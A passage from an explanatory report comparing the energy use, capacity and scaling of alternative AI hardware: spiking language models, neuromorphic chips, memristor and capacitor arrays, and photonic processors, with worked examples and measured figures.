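These savings are calculated as if every multiplication originally used the same amount of energy, including its share of data movement. An array could also store the attention data, but it would have to write new values for every token, and Wright and colleagues list accurate programming and wear from repeated writing as long-standing problems.

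A digital design with built-in weights runs into the same limit. *The Immutable Tensor Architecture* (2025) models a chip that uses about 50 times less energy per multiplication than a graphics processor that fetches every weight from memory. The chip would draw about 1 watt, but the ordinary processor beside it would draw 5 to 10 watts to compute attention. The paper estimates a gain of 10 to 15 times for the whole system.

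Digital hardware could also remove much of the waste that analog designers hope to eliminate. Manohararajah and Thangarasa propose a chip that keeps the weights and attention data beside the arithmetic. They estimate that it would use 0.52 millijoules per token when running a redesigned model of the same quality, with arithmetic taking 0.29 of that. Nobody has manufactured the chip. If it works as predicted, replacing its arithmetic with analog arithmetic that used no energy would reduce the energy per token by at most another factor of 2.3.

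### Comparing machines with the brain's 20 watts

Claims of a million-fold energy advantage often start from the brain's efficiency. *Recent Development in Analog Computation* (Xue, 2015) gives the brain 10¹⁵ operations per joule and a supercomputer 8.3 × 10⁹, and describes the gap as more than six orders of magnitude. Those figures differ by a factor of about 120,000, or about five orders of magnitude.

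More recent estimates give a much smaller gap still. Olin-Ammentorp assumes that the brain uses 20 watts and has about 500 trillion synapses, with an average of 0.7 firings a second. (His paper says "billion", but only trillions give his result.) These figures give nearly 20 trillion synaptic operations per joule, or 57 femtojoules per operation. An H100 GPU at full speed uses 12 times as much energy for an 8-bit multiplication. The true gap could be larger or smaller, because nobody knows how many multiplications are equivalent to one synaptic operation.

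Olin-Ammentorp also compares the energy the brain and language models use per token. People converse at 100 to 300 words a minute, and he counts two tokens per word, so a 20-watt brain uses 2 to 6 joules per token. He finds that language models on an ordinary graphics processor can use a similar amount or less. In *FCDC* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model on an older Nvidia chip used about 4.5 joules per token with 4-bit weights and 10.5 with 8-bit weights. The B300 measurements above come to between 0.35 and 1 joule, and Taalas's HC1 uses about 0.012, so by this measure both are already more efficient than the brain.

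The comparison favors the machines in one way, because Olin-Ammentorp includes any model that scores at least as well as GPT-2, which is much weaker than today's models. Tokens are also a poor measure of thought. Suppose someone thinks for a minute and then answers in 20 words, counted here as 40 tokens. The brain has used 1,200 joules, or 30 per token. A model that uses 1 joule per token would need only 40 joules to write the same answer directly, but 5,040 if it first wrote 5,000 tokens of reasoning. Whether the brain or the model is more efficient depends on how much reasoning the model needs to get the answer right.

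The brain also picks out what matters from what it senses, which a language model's users do for the model. Olin-Ammentorp cites an estimate that the senses can produce about 2 gigabytes a second, from which people select actions at around 10 bits a second. A driver who hears a strange rumble has to notice it among everything else before typing a question about it, and the model receives only the question.

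He sees the largest remaining gap in learning. Running a brain for twenty years takes about 3,500 kilowatt-hours. The 180 gigawatt-hours estimated earlier for training GPT-6 Astra, with chips at full speed, would power about 50,000 brains for that long. Spread over a billion users, that is 0.18 kilowatt-hours each, but a company can't share the energy this way if each user's model has to keep learning separately. Analog arithmetic would reduce the energy used for learning only if the hardware could also train networks, and Murmann notes that low precision harms training more than it harms running a finished network.

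### Thermodynamic computing

Some researchers want to use thermal noise, which digital logic spends energy to suppress. Fischer and colleagues point out that many physical systems settle into low-energy states by themselves. In thermodynamic computing, engineers choose the connections between the parts so that these states, or the noisy path towards them, produce an answer.

The physicist Stephen Whitelam has worked out in theory how such a machine could generate images. Like the diffusion models described earlier, it reverses a process that turns pictures into noise, but the machine's own random motion carries out each step, with no neural network calculating it. Training adjusts the connections to make the reversed process as likely as possible, which also keeps the machine's heat output low. Whitelam tested the idea in a digital simulation.

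An estimate that counts only this heat can make such a machine look extremely efficient. In an invented example with a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels, each of the 784 units gives off 100 kT, for a total of 0.3 femtojoules. A digital network with 100,000 weights that takes 100 steps would use about 2.5 microjoules for its multiplications, at 246 femtojoules each. The thermodynamic machine therefore appears 8 billion times more efficient.

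But the estimate leaves out the energy needed to read the image. By Murmann's formulas, one 4-bit conversion takes about 400 femtojoules, so 784 of them take 0.3 nanojoules, a million times the heat in the estimate. Reading the image once therefore cuts the advantage from 8 billion to about 8,000. Setting the connections and running the control electronics would reduce it further, as would comparing against a digital network with fewer weights or steps. The example also assumes that both machines make equally good pictures, which gets harder to achieve as the images become larger and more varied.

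## Neuromorphic chips and memristor arrays

Many of the best-known neuromorphic chips are digital. Intel's Loihi 2 and IBM's NorthPole both compute with ordinary logic gates, so if either turned out to be the best way to run AI, that would be a success for digital hardware. They count as neuromorphic because they keep memory beside the circuits that use it, though only Loihi 2 communicates by pulses. BrainScaleS-2, developed at Heidelberg University, is partly analog. Its neurons are circuits whose voltages vary continuously, but the pulses they exchange are all or nothing.

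### The spiking neuron

Most spiking networks use the leaky integrate-and-fire neuron. Its state is a single number, v, which represents the voltage across a nerve cell's membrane. Pan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *SpikingBrain*, give the rule for how v changes from one time step to the next. If the neuron returns to zero after each pulse, the rule is:

v(t+1) = λ × (1 − s(t)) × v(t) + x(t+1)

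Here x is the weighted sum of the incoming pulses, λ is the share of v that survives each step, and s is 1 if the neuron has just sent a pulse and 0 if it hasn't. The neuron sends a pulse whenever v reaches a threshold. With λ = 0.5 and a threshold of 1, it might behave like this:

| Step | Input x | Voltage v | Pulse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | no |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.7 | no |
| 3 | 0.7 | 1.05 | yes |
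| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | no |
| 5 | 0 | 0.2 | no |

By step 3, only 0.15 remains of the first input and 0.2 of the second, but together these are just enough for the third input to trigger a pulse.

Roy, Kosta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Breaking the memory wall* that a unit receiving a pulse only has to add the connection's weight, without multiplying, because a pulse always has the value 1. When no pulse arrives, the chip can skip the addition and may not have to read the weight from memory.

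The threshold makes these networks hard to train. Backpropagation corrects each weight based on how a small change in it would affect the output. At step 2 in the table, raising the input from 0.4 to 0.41 would raise the voltage from 0.7 to 0.71, and the neuron would still send nothing. The calculated effect is zero, so the weight gets no correction. Researchers usually get around this by calculating the corrections as if the threshold were a smooth curve, which makes them approximate. In deep networks, pulses can also die out before they reach the last layer. Pan and colleagues add that the leak and reset make training slower and less stable, and that a fixed threshold can leave many neurons silent or constantly active.

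### The largest spiking language models

The largest spiking language models avoid most of these difficulties because their developers trained them as ordinary networks. Pan and colleagues started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open transformer with 7 billion parameters, replaced most of its attention with versions that need less computation, and trained it on about 150 billion more tokens. They made SpikingBrain-7B, which kept the original size, and SpikingBrain-76B, a mixture of experts that uses 12 billion of its 76 billion parameters for each token. They converted the numbers passing between layers into pulses only after this training.

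The conversion can write a number in binary, with a pulse for each 1. The number 5 is 101 in binary, so it becomes pulses at the first and third of three steps. A unit with weight 3 shifts its weight two binary places for the first pulse, which gives 12, and adds 3 for the second, which gives 15, or 5 × 3. The simplified neuron has no leak, and the network computes what an ordinary network with low-precision whole numbers would compute. Its scores therefore show that pulses can carry an ordinary network's numbers, but not whether the timing of pulses in the brain contributes to intelligence. More precise numbers also need more steps, and *Kirin* (Wang, Yan and Chen, 2026) identifies the resulting delay as a main problem with such conversions.

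Converting SpikingBrain-76B to pulses lowered its average on seven tests only slightly, from 73.0 to 71.3. The earlier changes to the network lowered scores more. Before conversion, SpikingBrain-7B scored 65.8 on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 74.2 for the Qwen model it came from. SpikingBrain-76B scored slightly below Qwen2.5-7B on all five tests that Pan and colleagues report for both, despite having ten times as many parameters.

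The 2026 successor is smaller. Pan, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *SpikingBrain2.0*, converted Qwen3-4B into a 5-billion-parameter model in about 4,700 hours of processor time, which 32 processors can complete in a week. Before conversion to pulses, it came close to the original on general knowledge and school arithmetic but fell well short on long texts and competition mathematics:

| Test | SpikingBrain2.0 | Qwen3-4B |
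|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.0 | 73.1 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 81.2 | 85.2 |
| RULER (finding information in long texts) | 50.9 | 62.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics, reasoning versions) | 33.3 | 76.7 |

Further training raised the AIME score to 46.7. Pan and colleagues attribute the remaining gap mainly to a lack of equally hard problems in their training data, which is plausible, since they used only open data. Switching to pulses then lowered the average score across eight tests by less than half a point.

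### What the pulses save

SpikingBrain-7B encodes each number in an average of 1.13 pulses. Pan and colleagues estimate that the resulting additions would use 0.034 picojoules per weight, about a seventh of the energy of an ordinary 8-bit multiplication and addition in the same chip technology. This estimate leaves out memory, which usually uses much more energy than arithmetic in a language model. A chip can skip reading a weight only if the weight's input sends no pulses, and just 18.4 percent of inputs are silent for a given token. Batching reduces that saving, because two requests with unrelated patterns of silence both leave the same input silent only about 3 percent of the time.

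For SpikingBrain2.0, Pan and colleagues designed a digital circuit that adds weights in response to pulses, and compared it in simulation with an ordinary 8-bit multiplier array. The pulse circuit took up 71 percent less area and drew 317 milliwatts instead of 593. But it needs seven steps for each 8-bit number, so its lower power does not necessarily mean it uses less energy. If the ordinary array accepts a new number every clock tick, the pulse circuit would use 3.7 times as much energy for the same work. The comparison does not include speed, so the pulse circuit could use much less energy per answer, slightly less, or more.

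### Do spiking models scale?

Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, measured how spiking language models improve when trained from scratch with more computation. They compared a spiking network with two ordinary ones. The first was the same recurrent design without pulses, and the second was a transformer. For each training budget they tried several sizes and estimated the lowest loss each design could reach:

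| Training calculations | Transformer | Recurrent network | Spiking network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10¹⁷ | 3.20 | 3.36 | 3.70 |
| 10¹⁸ | 3.01 | 3.18 | 3.48 |
| 3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.88 | 3.03 | 3.30 |
| 10¹⁹ | 2.67 | 2.84 | 3.06 |

The recurrent design accounts for about 0.16 of the spiking network's disadvantage at every compute budget. The pulses account for the rest, which shrinks from 0.34 to 0.23 as computation grows. If that part kept shrinking at the same rate, it would disappear at around 10²² calculations. Saunders and colleagues say this is untested, and one of their results suggests otherwise. A formula they fitted to all the spiking runs levels off at a loss of about 2.7, and the transformer had already achieved a lower loss at 10¹⁹ calculations. They don't rely on the 2.7 figure because they had only 19 runs to determine the formula's five constants.

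So far, at every budget where the comparison is possible, the spiking network has done worse than a transformer trained with a tenth as much computation. The same was true of a larger spiking model with 2.4 billion parameters, which reached 2.76 after 10²⁰ calculations. The best size for a spiking network grows about 3.6-fold when computation grows tenfold. So a spiking model as good as a given transformer would probably need several times as many parameters, and reading them from memory would use up some of the energy its pulses save.

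Other spiking models of 2026 are about as small. *BiSpikCLM* (2026) describes one with 1.3 billion parameters that learned by imitating an ordinary model on up to 25 billion tokens, and could hold a simple conversation after 10 billion. In *Winner-Take-All Spiking Transformer for Language Modeling* (2026), increasing a network from 0.4 to 1 billion parameters improved its scores by about half a point, but the network was trained on only 100 million tokens, far too few for its size. Training it on five times as much text raised its question-answering score by another 2.9 points. Training GPT-6 Astra took more than nine million times as much computation as the largest run by Saunders and colleagues, so nobody yet knows how spiking models would compare at the scale of today's leading models.

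### Digital neuromorphic chips and the four tests

NorthPole passes the first of the four tests for rival hardware, which is whether the hardware can run a large enough model. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) describes a rack of 288 NorthPole cards that runs a single model with 70 billion parameters. At that density, a model with 10¹² parameters would need about 15 racks drawing 450 kilowatts, which an ordinary data centre could supply.

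The second test is energy use at equal quality. The NorthPole rack draws 30 kilowatts and can instead run three copies of an 8-billion-parameter model, giving each user a token every 2.8 milliseconds. That is about 1 joule per token if each copy serves 28 people, or 3 joules if 28 people share the whole rack. Taalas's HC1, which has a similar-sized model built in, uses about 0.012 joules per token. Only the NorthPole figure includes the servers around the cards, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of at least 80 times. NorthPole's advantage over the HC1 is that its owner can load a new model.

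Loihi 2 has run only small language models. *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu et al., 2025) adapts a 370-million-parameter model that avoids matrix multiplication. In preliminary results, it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The gain is useful for a battery-powered device but far smaller than the thousandfold saving that Unconventional AI hopes for. Intel's largest neuromorphic machine, Hala Point, combines 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and has 128 billion synapses. A model with 10¹² weights would need about 9,000 Loihi 2 chips.

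Both chips pass the third test, on training and manufacture, fairly easily. Factories make them with standard methods, and developers can train a network on ordinary processors and load exactly the same weights onto every chip. Both chips are digital, so neither can pass the fourth test, which requires a task that no digital simulation can do.

### BrainScaleS

In each analog neuron of BrainScaleS, a capacitor charges and leaks, and its voltage follows a continuous version of the equation for v, so the circuit does not have to calculate v step by step. *Synapse Loss Estimation for the BrainScaleS Wafer-scale Neuromorphic System* (2026) reports that a first-generation wafer contains nearly 200,000 neurons and about 44 million synapses and runs 10,000 times faster than biology, so it can reproduce a day of neural activity in about 9 seconds. This speed could be very useful for studying slow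 processes such as learning.

A language model with 10¹² weights would need about 23,000 of the original BrainScaleS wafers, which have 44 million synapses each. The newer BrainScaleS-2 chip has 512 neurons and 131,072 synapses, and *A Unified Interconnection Network for Chiplet-Based Scaling of the BrainScaleS Neuromorphic System* (2026) explains why fitting more onto a chip is difficult. Digital circuits shrink with each new manufacturing process, but the analog core benefits much less. Its neurons also run continuously and can't pause, so connected chips have to exchange pulses without waiting for one another.

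The BrainScaleS chip can also do ordinary matrix multiplication. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes using it with 128 inputs, 256 outputs, about 33,000 signed weights and an 8-bit converter on each column. Nobody has run a large language model on BrainScaleS, so its energy use at equal quality is unknown. The chip also doesn't support the claim that analog hardware can do something digital hardware in principle cannot, since researchers simulate the same model of a patch of cortex on conventional processors, graphics chips and neuromorphic hardware, and compare them on speed and energy.

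### How a memristor array multiplies

A memristor array works like the three resistors described at the start, but with many output wires. Each input voltage goes to a whole row, and each column wire collects current from the memristors along it. If Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the memristor in row i and column j, and Vᵢ is the voltage on row i, the currents in column j add up to:

Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + …

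Suppose the conductances are 2 and 1 microsiemens in the first column, and 1 and 3 in the second. Inputs of 0.1 and 0.2 volts then produce currents of 0.4 microamperes in the first column and 0.7 in the second. An array of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns performs a million multiplications at once.

A memristor never stores a weight exactly. To set one, a control circuit applies a pulse, checks the conductance, and repeats until the value is close enough. *Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025), a study led by IBM Research, describes the errors that remain. Some of the error stays constant after the device is set, and each reading adds noise. The conductance also drifts over time, especially in phase-change memory, which stores a weight by making part of a material glassy and part crystalline. If conductance falls by 10 percent with every tenfold increase in time since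 programming, it falls by the same percentage between the first minute and the tenth as between the first year and the tenth. When all the devices drift by the same proportion, the chip can multiply its outputs by a correction. It can't fix uneven drift this way, so Ulmann and colleagues expect some arrays to need periodic recalibration or retraining.

Memristors also wear out when rewritten. A digital processor can load one layer of a network, use it, and replace it with the next. A memristor array that did the same for a 32-layer model at 100 tokens a second would rewrite every device 3,200 times a second, and devices that survived a million rewrites would fail in about five minutes. So in practice, every weight needs its own device. Weights are also hard to change accurately, because equal pulses don't produce equal changes and often move the conductance further in one direction than the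 other. *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware* (Li, Wu and Chen, 2026) therefore leaves the original weights unchanged when adapting a language model to a new task. It trains a small add-on instead, and accumulates tiny changes until they are large enough for the device to register.

### How many chips a large model would need

Every weight in a memristor array needs its own device, so capacity matters more for memristors than for digital processors. A chip can combine many arrays, but analog chips still hold fewer than 100 million parameters. Mythic's M1076, one of the largest on the market, stores up to 80 million. A model with 10¹² parameters would fill 12,500 of these chips, which would all have to exchange data for every token. HC1, a digital chip, holds 8 billion parameters, a hundred times as many as the M1076.

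Büchel and colleagues expect three-dimensional memory, which stacks memory cells in layers, to hold models with billions or even trillions of parameters in a small space. They also cite a projection that it could run mixtures of experts with up to a thousand times the energy efficiency of graphics processors. So far, however, analog chips have run only small neural networks, with fewer than 50 million parameters.

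### Language models that tolerate noise

Ordinary language models lose accuracy on analog hardware because the hardware's errors are large relative to the models' small weights. If the largest weight in a column is 1 and the error is typically 0.02, a weight of 0.05 may be wrong by 40 percent. Büchel and colleagues found a fairly general way to make models tolerate these errors. They had a model generate training text, then trained a copy to match the original's probabilities on that text while adding random errors to the copy's weights. The errors were about 2 to 3 percent of the largest weight in each column and changed at every step, so the copy could do well only if it didn't depend on the exact value of any one weight.

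Büchel and colleagues used 20 billion tokens, less than 1 percent of the original training text, to adapt Phi-3-mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion, to analog hardware. Under realistic analog noise, the adapted models performed about as well as digital versions with 4-bit weights and 8-bit inputs. This result is important because it means that a language model does not need precise weights. It also helps competing digital hardware, since Büchel and colleagues report that the same adapted models run well on low-precision digital chips.

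The noise came from measurements of real devices, but the models ran in simulation, with attention and all other steps in 16-bit digital arithmetic. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) notes that earlier studies of analog language models covered only 1 to 3 billion parameters, though Li and colleagues have since studied models with up to 8 billion. The type of model may matter as well. A diffusion language model fills in a whole passage over several rounds instead of generating one token at a time. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) finds that errors in analog weights hurt such models less, apparently because each word is fixed later, when more context is available.

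### Solving matrix equations

An array can also work backwards, from currents to the voltages that produce them. In the small example above, a circuit could start from 0.4 and 0.7 microamperes and find 0.1 and 0.2 volts. Amplifiers feed their outputs back into the array and keep adjusting until the array's currents balance those the engineer has applied. The voltages at that point are the solution. The circuit reaches it by settling, whereas a digital computer would need many steps for a large matrix.

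But some equations greatly magnify small errors. The equations x + y = 2 and x + 1.01y = 2.01 have the solution x = 1, y = 1. If the memristor for 1.01 is 1 percent too conductive, at about 1.02, the circuit settles at x = 1.5 and y = 0.5. Ulmann and colleagues describe two remedies. Engineers can split each number among several devices that each need only a few distinct levels. They can also calculate how far the first answer is from satisfying the equations, solve again for the correction, and repeat. If every round leaves 5 percent of the previous error, six rounds are enough for 24-bit precision. In October 2025 a team at Peking University reached 24 bits this way with memristor chips, on matrices of 16 by 16.

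The start-up Anatrix has since put the approach on a single chip, the AX100. Global Times' *Chinese firm unveils world's first fully integrated analog chip* (2026) reports that it solves a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. The chip draws about 80 milliwatts, according to RFID世界网's *首颗全集成模拟计算芯片流片* (2026), so each solution uses at most about 8 nanojoules.

Anatrix tested the AX100 on second-order training, a demanding way to train neural networks. Ordinary training calculates which way to change each weight. Second-order training also accounts for how that direction would change along the way, which allows better steps but requires solving matrix equations. The method used with the chip reduced the resources needed to update the weights by 92 percent for one network and 56 percent for another. The networks had 2.93 million and 2.72 million parameters, while the largest language models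 have hundreds of thousands of times more. The figures cover only the updating step, so the reduction for a whole training run would be smaller. A full second-order matrix for 2.93 million parameters would have nearly 9 trillion entries, and large models would depend even more on approximations that break the matrix into small blocks. The AX100 looks more immediately useful for mobile networks and robots, which often need quick solutions to small matrix equations.

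### Analog memory for attention

Attention is a poor fit for memristors because its data changes with every token, and repeated rewriting wears memristors out. *Analog In-Memory Computing Attention Mechanism for Fast and Energy-Efficient Large Language Models* (2024) proposes gain cells instead, which avoid this wear by storing each number as charge on a small capacitor. One array holds a key for each earlier token, a list of numbers used to measure that token's relevance. The array compares the newest token with all the keys at once. The results pass as timed pulses to a second array, which holds the information from each earlier token and adds it up, giving more weight to tokens whose keys match better.

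However, the charge leaks away, falling to 37 percent after 5 milliseconds in the silicon version. At HC1's speed of 17,000 tokens a second, that is enough time for 85 tokens. At NorthPole's 2.8 milliseconds per token, a cell would lose 43 percent of its charge before the next token arrived. To use a long text, a model would need either frequent refreshing of the charge or transistors made from a different material, which could hold it for orders of magnitude longer.

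### Capacitors and flash

The companies closest to selling analog AI chips at scale don't use memristors. EnCharge, which grew out of research at Princeton, stores weights as bits in ordinary digital memory and adds the products of weights and inputs as charge on capacitors made from the chip's metal wiring. A capacitor's value depends mainly on its shape, which factories control very accurately, so the chip avoids most of the variation and drift of memristors. Using digital memory also lets it rewrite its weights freely. The design's weakness is capacity, because this kind of memory takes up a lot of space and, as Büchel and colleagues point out, its cells have stopped shrinking. Mythic uses flash memory instead. Charge trapped inside each transistor sets how much current it passes, so one transistor can store a whole weight. Flash is denser, but it wears out with rewriting and its values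 can drift.

It is hard to judge whether these chips or memristor arrays save energy at equal quality, because nobody has published measurements of a large language model running on them from start to finish. Running trained networks can take more than 90 percent of an AI system's energy and cost, according to Ulmann and colleagues, so savings there would matter commercially even if the chips could never train a network. Manufacturing is less of an obstacle than capacity. Factories already make flash and metal capacitors in huge quantities, and Anatrix says established processes can produce the AX100. But engineers still have to calibrate each chip and usually adapt the network to analog errors, which they don't have to do for NorthPole or HC1.

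The evidence from memristors weighs against the claim that analog hardware could, in principle, reach general AI where digital hardware cannot. The noise-tolerant versions of Phi-3-mini and Llama answered their test questions in a digital simulation of an analog chip, so the simulation already does whatever the chip would do.

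## Photonic processors

A photonic processor multiplies numbers by making light waves interfere or by dimming them. Light is very well suited to computing weighted sums but poorly suited to most other steps in a neural network, so the photonic machines that run language models use digital electronics for much of the computation.

### Two numbers through an interferometer

An interferometer splits light between two paths and then recombines it. On a chip the paths are waveguides, narrow channels that guide light as an optical fibre does. Two waveguides run side by side and come very close at two points called couplers, where each passes half its power to the other. Light that crosses over shifts by a quarter of a wavelength. Between the couplers, a small heater or a voltage shifts the wave in the upper waveguide by an adjustable angle θ, where 360 degrees is a full wavelength. Apart from a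 phase shift that both outputs share, the interferometer multiplies its inputs by this two-by-two matrix:

| | Upper input | Lower input |
|---|---|---|
| Upper output | sin(θ/2) | cos(θ/2) |
| Lower output | cos(θ/2) | −sin(θ/2) |

Suppose the adjustable phase shift θ is 73.7 degrees, so sin(θ/2) is 0.6 and cos(θ/2) is 0.8, and waves with amplitudes 3 and 1 enter the upper and lower waveguides in step. After the first coupler, both waves have an amplitude of 2.24, and only their phases reflect the difference between the inputs. The upper wave is 53 degrees behind the lower one, and the phase shift moves it to 21 degrees ahead. At the second coupler the waves interfere, leaving amplitudes of 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.6 in the upper waveguide and 0.8 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = 1.8 in the lower one.

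Detectors measure intensity, so they register 6.76 and 3.24. Electronics can then take the square roots. The two intensities add up to 10, the same total as the input intensities, because the interferometer only redistributes the light.

### From one interferometer to a mesh

If a third waveguide carries an amplitude of 2, a second interferometer with the same setting can mix it with the 1.8 to produce 2.68 and 0.24. The 0.24 equals 0.64 × 3 − 0.48 × 1 − 0.6 × 2, which is a weighted sum of all three inputs. With a third interferometer on the first two waveguides, and phase shifters to keep the waves in step, the mesh can apply any three-by-three matrix that preserves total power. *What is next for LLMs?* (Li, Xin and colleagues, 2025) explains that the same construction works for any number of waveguides.

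Most weight matrices don't preserve power, so engineers use two meshes with a row of dimming filters between them. For 64 inputs and 64 outputs, this takes 4,032 interferometers and 64 filters, and the light passes through up to 128 interferometers in sequence. If each one lost 2 percent of the light, less than 8 percent would reach the detectors. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) dates the first on-chip neural network of this kind to 2017, when a mesh recognised spoken vowels.

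### Rings and open space

A ring resonator is a tiny loop beside a waveguide. It captures light whose wavelength fits around the loop a whole number of times, and retuning it slightly changes how much it captures. Each input can therefore travel on its own wavelength, with one ring applying each weight and a detector adding up the light that arrives. *Light-Bound Transformers* (2026) describes a design that uses 32 wavelengths across 64 waveguide arms, enough for 2,048 weights at once. It adds up the light with paired detectors and processes larger matrices in blocks over many cycles.

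Other machines send light through open space. In some, lenses spread each input over a row of pixels, each pixel dims the light according to its weight, and more lenses gather each column onto a detector. In others, a series of patterned surfaces shifts the light's phase at every point, and the light spreads out and interferes between surfaces. Open space lets these machines use a third dimension, as the proposed glass block would.

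### Light as wiring between digital chips

The most commercially advanced use of light in AI hardware is the optical interconnect, which carries ordinary 0s and 1s between digital chips and does no arithmetic. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* classifies the photonic processors it covers as research and Lightmatter's Passage interconnect, which carries 114 terabits a second, as an early product. At that speed, reading the one-exabyte model described earlier would take about 20 hours instead of 90 days.

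Lightmatter built one of the best-known photonic processors, but its chief executive, Nicholas Harris, says in the company's *A New Kind of Computer* that the problem to solve today is connecting millions of chips. If optical interconnects succeed, they will make digital scaling easier.

### Light passes through light

Light beams ordinarily pass through each other unchanged, so many signals can share one waveguide. But this also means that one beam usually can't switch another, so most designers leave the nonlinear step to electronics, which then use the result to drive a new light source.

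Some materials offer an alternative because they respond differently to bright and dim light. Li and colleagues describe rings coated with a phase-change material that blocks weak signals and passes strong ones. Penn Engineering reports a chip that performs nonlinear functions with light, which senior researcher Liang Feng describes as a first for photonics. But such materials usually absorb some of the signal, so a network with many layers would also need optical amplifiers.

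### No dense optical memory

Light is hard to store because it keeps moving. Keeping a signal in optical fibre for 2.8 milliseconds, the time NorthPole takes per token, would require about 560 kilometres of fibre. Photonic machines can hold fixed weights in the settings of their components, but they keep large models and attention data in electronic memory. Li and colleagues conclude that photonic hardware for language models needs breakthroughs in memory, especially for long texts.

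### Parts far larger than transistors

A waveguide has to be roughly as wide as the wavelength it carries, and the parts that adjust the light are much bigger. Dumé (2025), in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers*, gives the size of one Lightmatter core as 14 by 24.96 millimetres. The core holds 128 × 128 weights, so each weight takes up about 0.02 square millimetres. At that density, 10¹² weights would cover 21,000 square metres, or about three football pitches. Taalas's HC1 holds nearly 500,000 times as many weights as the core, on a somewhat larger chip.

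Photonic processors usually reuse a small core, loading one block of weights after another. Unlike memristors, most optical modulators don't wear out from repeated reloading. But every new block has to come from digital memory, which brings back the memory wall.

### Lightmatter's processor

Ahmed, Baghdadi and colleagues (2025) describe Lightmatter's processor in *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration*, published in Nature. The processor ran ResNet (an image classifier), BERT (an early transformer that classifies text), and a network that plays Atari games. Standard versions of ResNet and BERT have between about ten million and a few hundred million parameters. Lightmatter's *Building What Comes Next* adds a small text generator trained on Shakespeare and a network that outlines pets in photographs. Ahmed and colleagues report "near-electronic precision for many workloads",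 so accuracy may have fallen short on others.

The networks ran without retraining, partly because of two techniques that Lightmatter describes. The first scales each block of numbers by its largest value, so that large numbers elsewhere in the network don't cause small ones to be lost. The second amplifies the analog result before converting it to digital form. Amplifying it eightfold lets the same converter capture three more bits of fine detail, but the largest results may then exceed the converter's range.

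Light did the matrix multiplication, and electronics did everything else, including control, memory and conversion. The package has 50 billion transistors. Lightmatter reports 1 million photonic components in one account and over 200,000 in another, so transistors outnumber them by at least 50,000 to one. Many of these transistors are in the circuits needed to stabilise each photonic component individually, because light is sensitive to temperature.

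Lightmatter's processor performs 65.5 trillion operations a second on 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of light. That is 1.2 picojoules per operation, more than the roughly 0.7 an H100 uses at full speed on 16-bit numbers. The H100's figure includes its memory, while Lightmatter's covers only the processor and leaves out the two conventional host processors in its server. Lightmatter's processor was, however, a research chip competing with a mature product.

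Faster optics wouldn't help much with a large model either, because reading the weights from memory would take longer than the multiplications. At this speed, the multiplications for one pass through 10¹² weights would take about 30 milliseconds. Reading those weights, at one byte each, would take 125 milliseconds with memory as fast as a B200's.

### Microsoft's analog optical computer

*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization* (Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues, 2025) describes a machine that avoids converting to digital after every step. Sixteen tiny lamps shine through a screen whose pixels hold the weights, and sixteen detectors add up the light. Analog electronics then apply the nonlinear function and set the lamps for the next round. Each round takes about 20 nanoseconds, and the machine repeats the process until its values stop changing.

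The loop also limits noise. In a simplified version with one value, each round halves the value and adds 1. The value settles at 2 from any starting point, because each round halves its distance from 2. A disturbance of 0.08 shrinks to 0.04, then 0.02, so errors die away instead of building up through a long chain of layers.

The machine classified handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing, and fitted two curves. It also solved small optimisation problems, such as reconstructing one line of a medical test image. On the pictures, its answers matched those of a digital simulation 99.8 percent of the time, and it was slightly more accurate than a simple digital network with the same number of parameters. Fitting curves was harder, and Kalinin and colleagues had to average 11 runs to get smooth results.

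The optical part held 256 weights, or 4,096 when it ran 16 small networks in turn. A digital input layer first reduced each picture from 784 numbers to 16, which took 12,544 weights, so only about 2 percent of the weights in the 256-weight version were optical. Training was entirely digital.

Kalinin and colleagues project that a future machine with 25 modules, 100 million weights and a power draw of 800 watts would perform 500 trillion operations per joule, more than 100 times the efficiency of a leading graphics processor. Every weight would stay in place and be used in 2 billion multiplications a second. At the same density, a model with 10¹² weights would need 250,000 modules and 8 megawatts, which a large data centre could supply. But liquid-crystal screens like the one in this machine change far too slowly to hold attention data.

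### UCLA's image generator

In *Optical generative models*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) generated images with a single pass of light. A digital network turns random noise into a pattern of phase shifts on a screen. Laser light picks up the pattern, crosses a second patterned surface and forms the image on a camera. Light waves only add, but encoding the pattern as phase shifts makes the process nonlinear, because doubling a phase shift does not double the wave.

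The experiments produced handwritten digits, clothing and pictures in the style of Van Gogh. On a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, the digits scored 131 and the clothing 181. For the sharpest Van Gogh pictures, the digital network had 580 million parameters and the optical surface had 1 million adjustable points. The optical system learned from a conventional diffusion model with 1.07 billion parameters.

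The paper breaks down the estimated energy per picture unusually clearly:

| | Handwritten digit | Van Gogh-style picture |
|---|---|---|
| Digital network before the light | 0.003–0.033 mJ | 1.1–12.4 J |
| Input screen | 30–58 mJ | 30–58 mJ |
| Laser, per colour | under 0.8 mJ | under 0.8 mJ |
| Ordinary diffusion, 1,000 steps | 140–1,580 mJ | 265–2,916 J |
| Faster digital diffusion | 7–79 mJ | 13–146 J |

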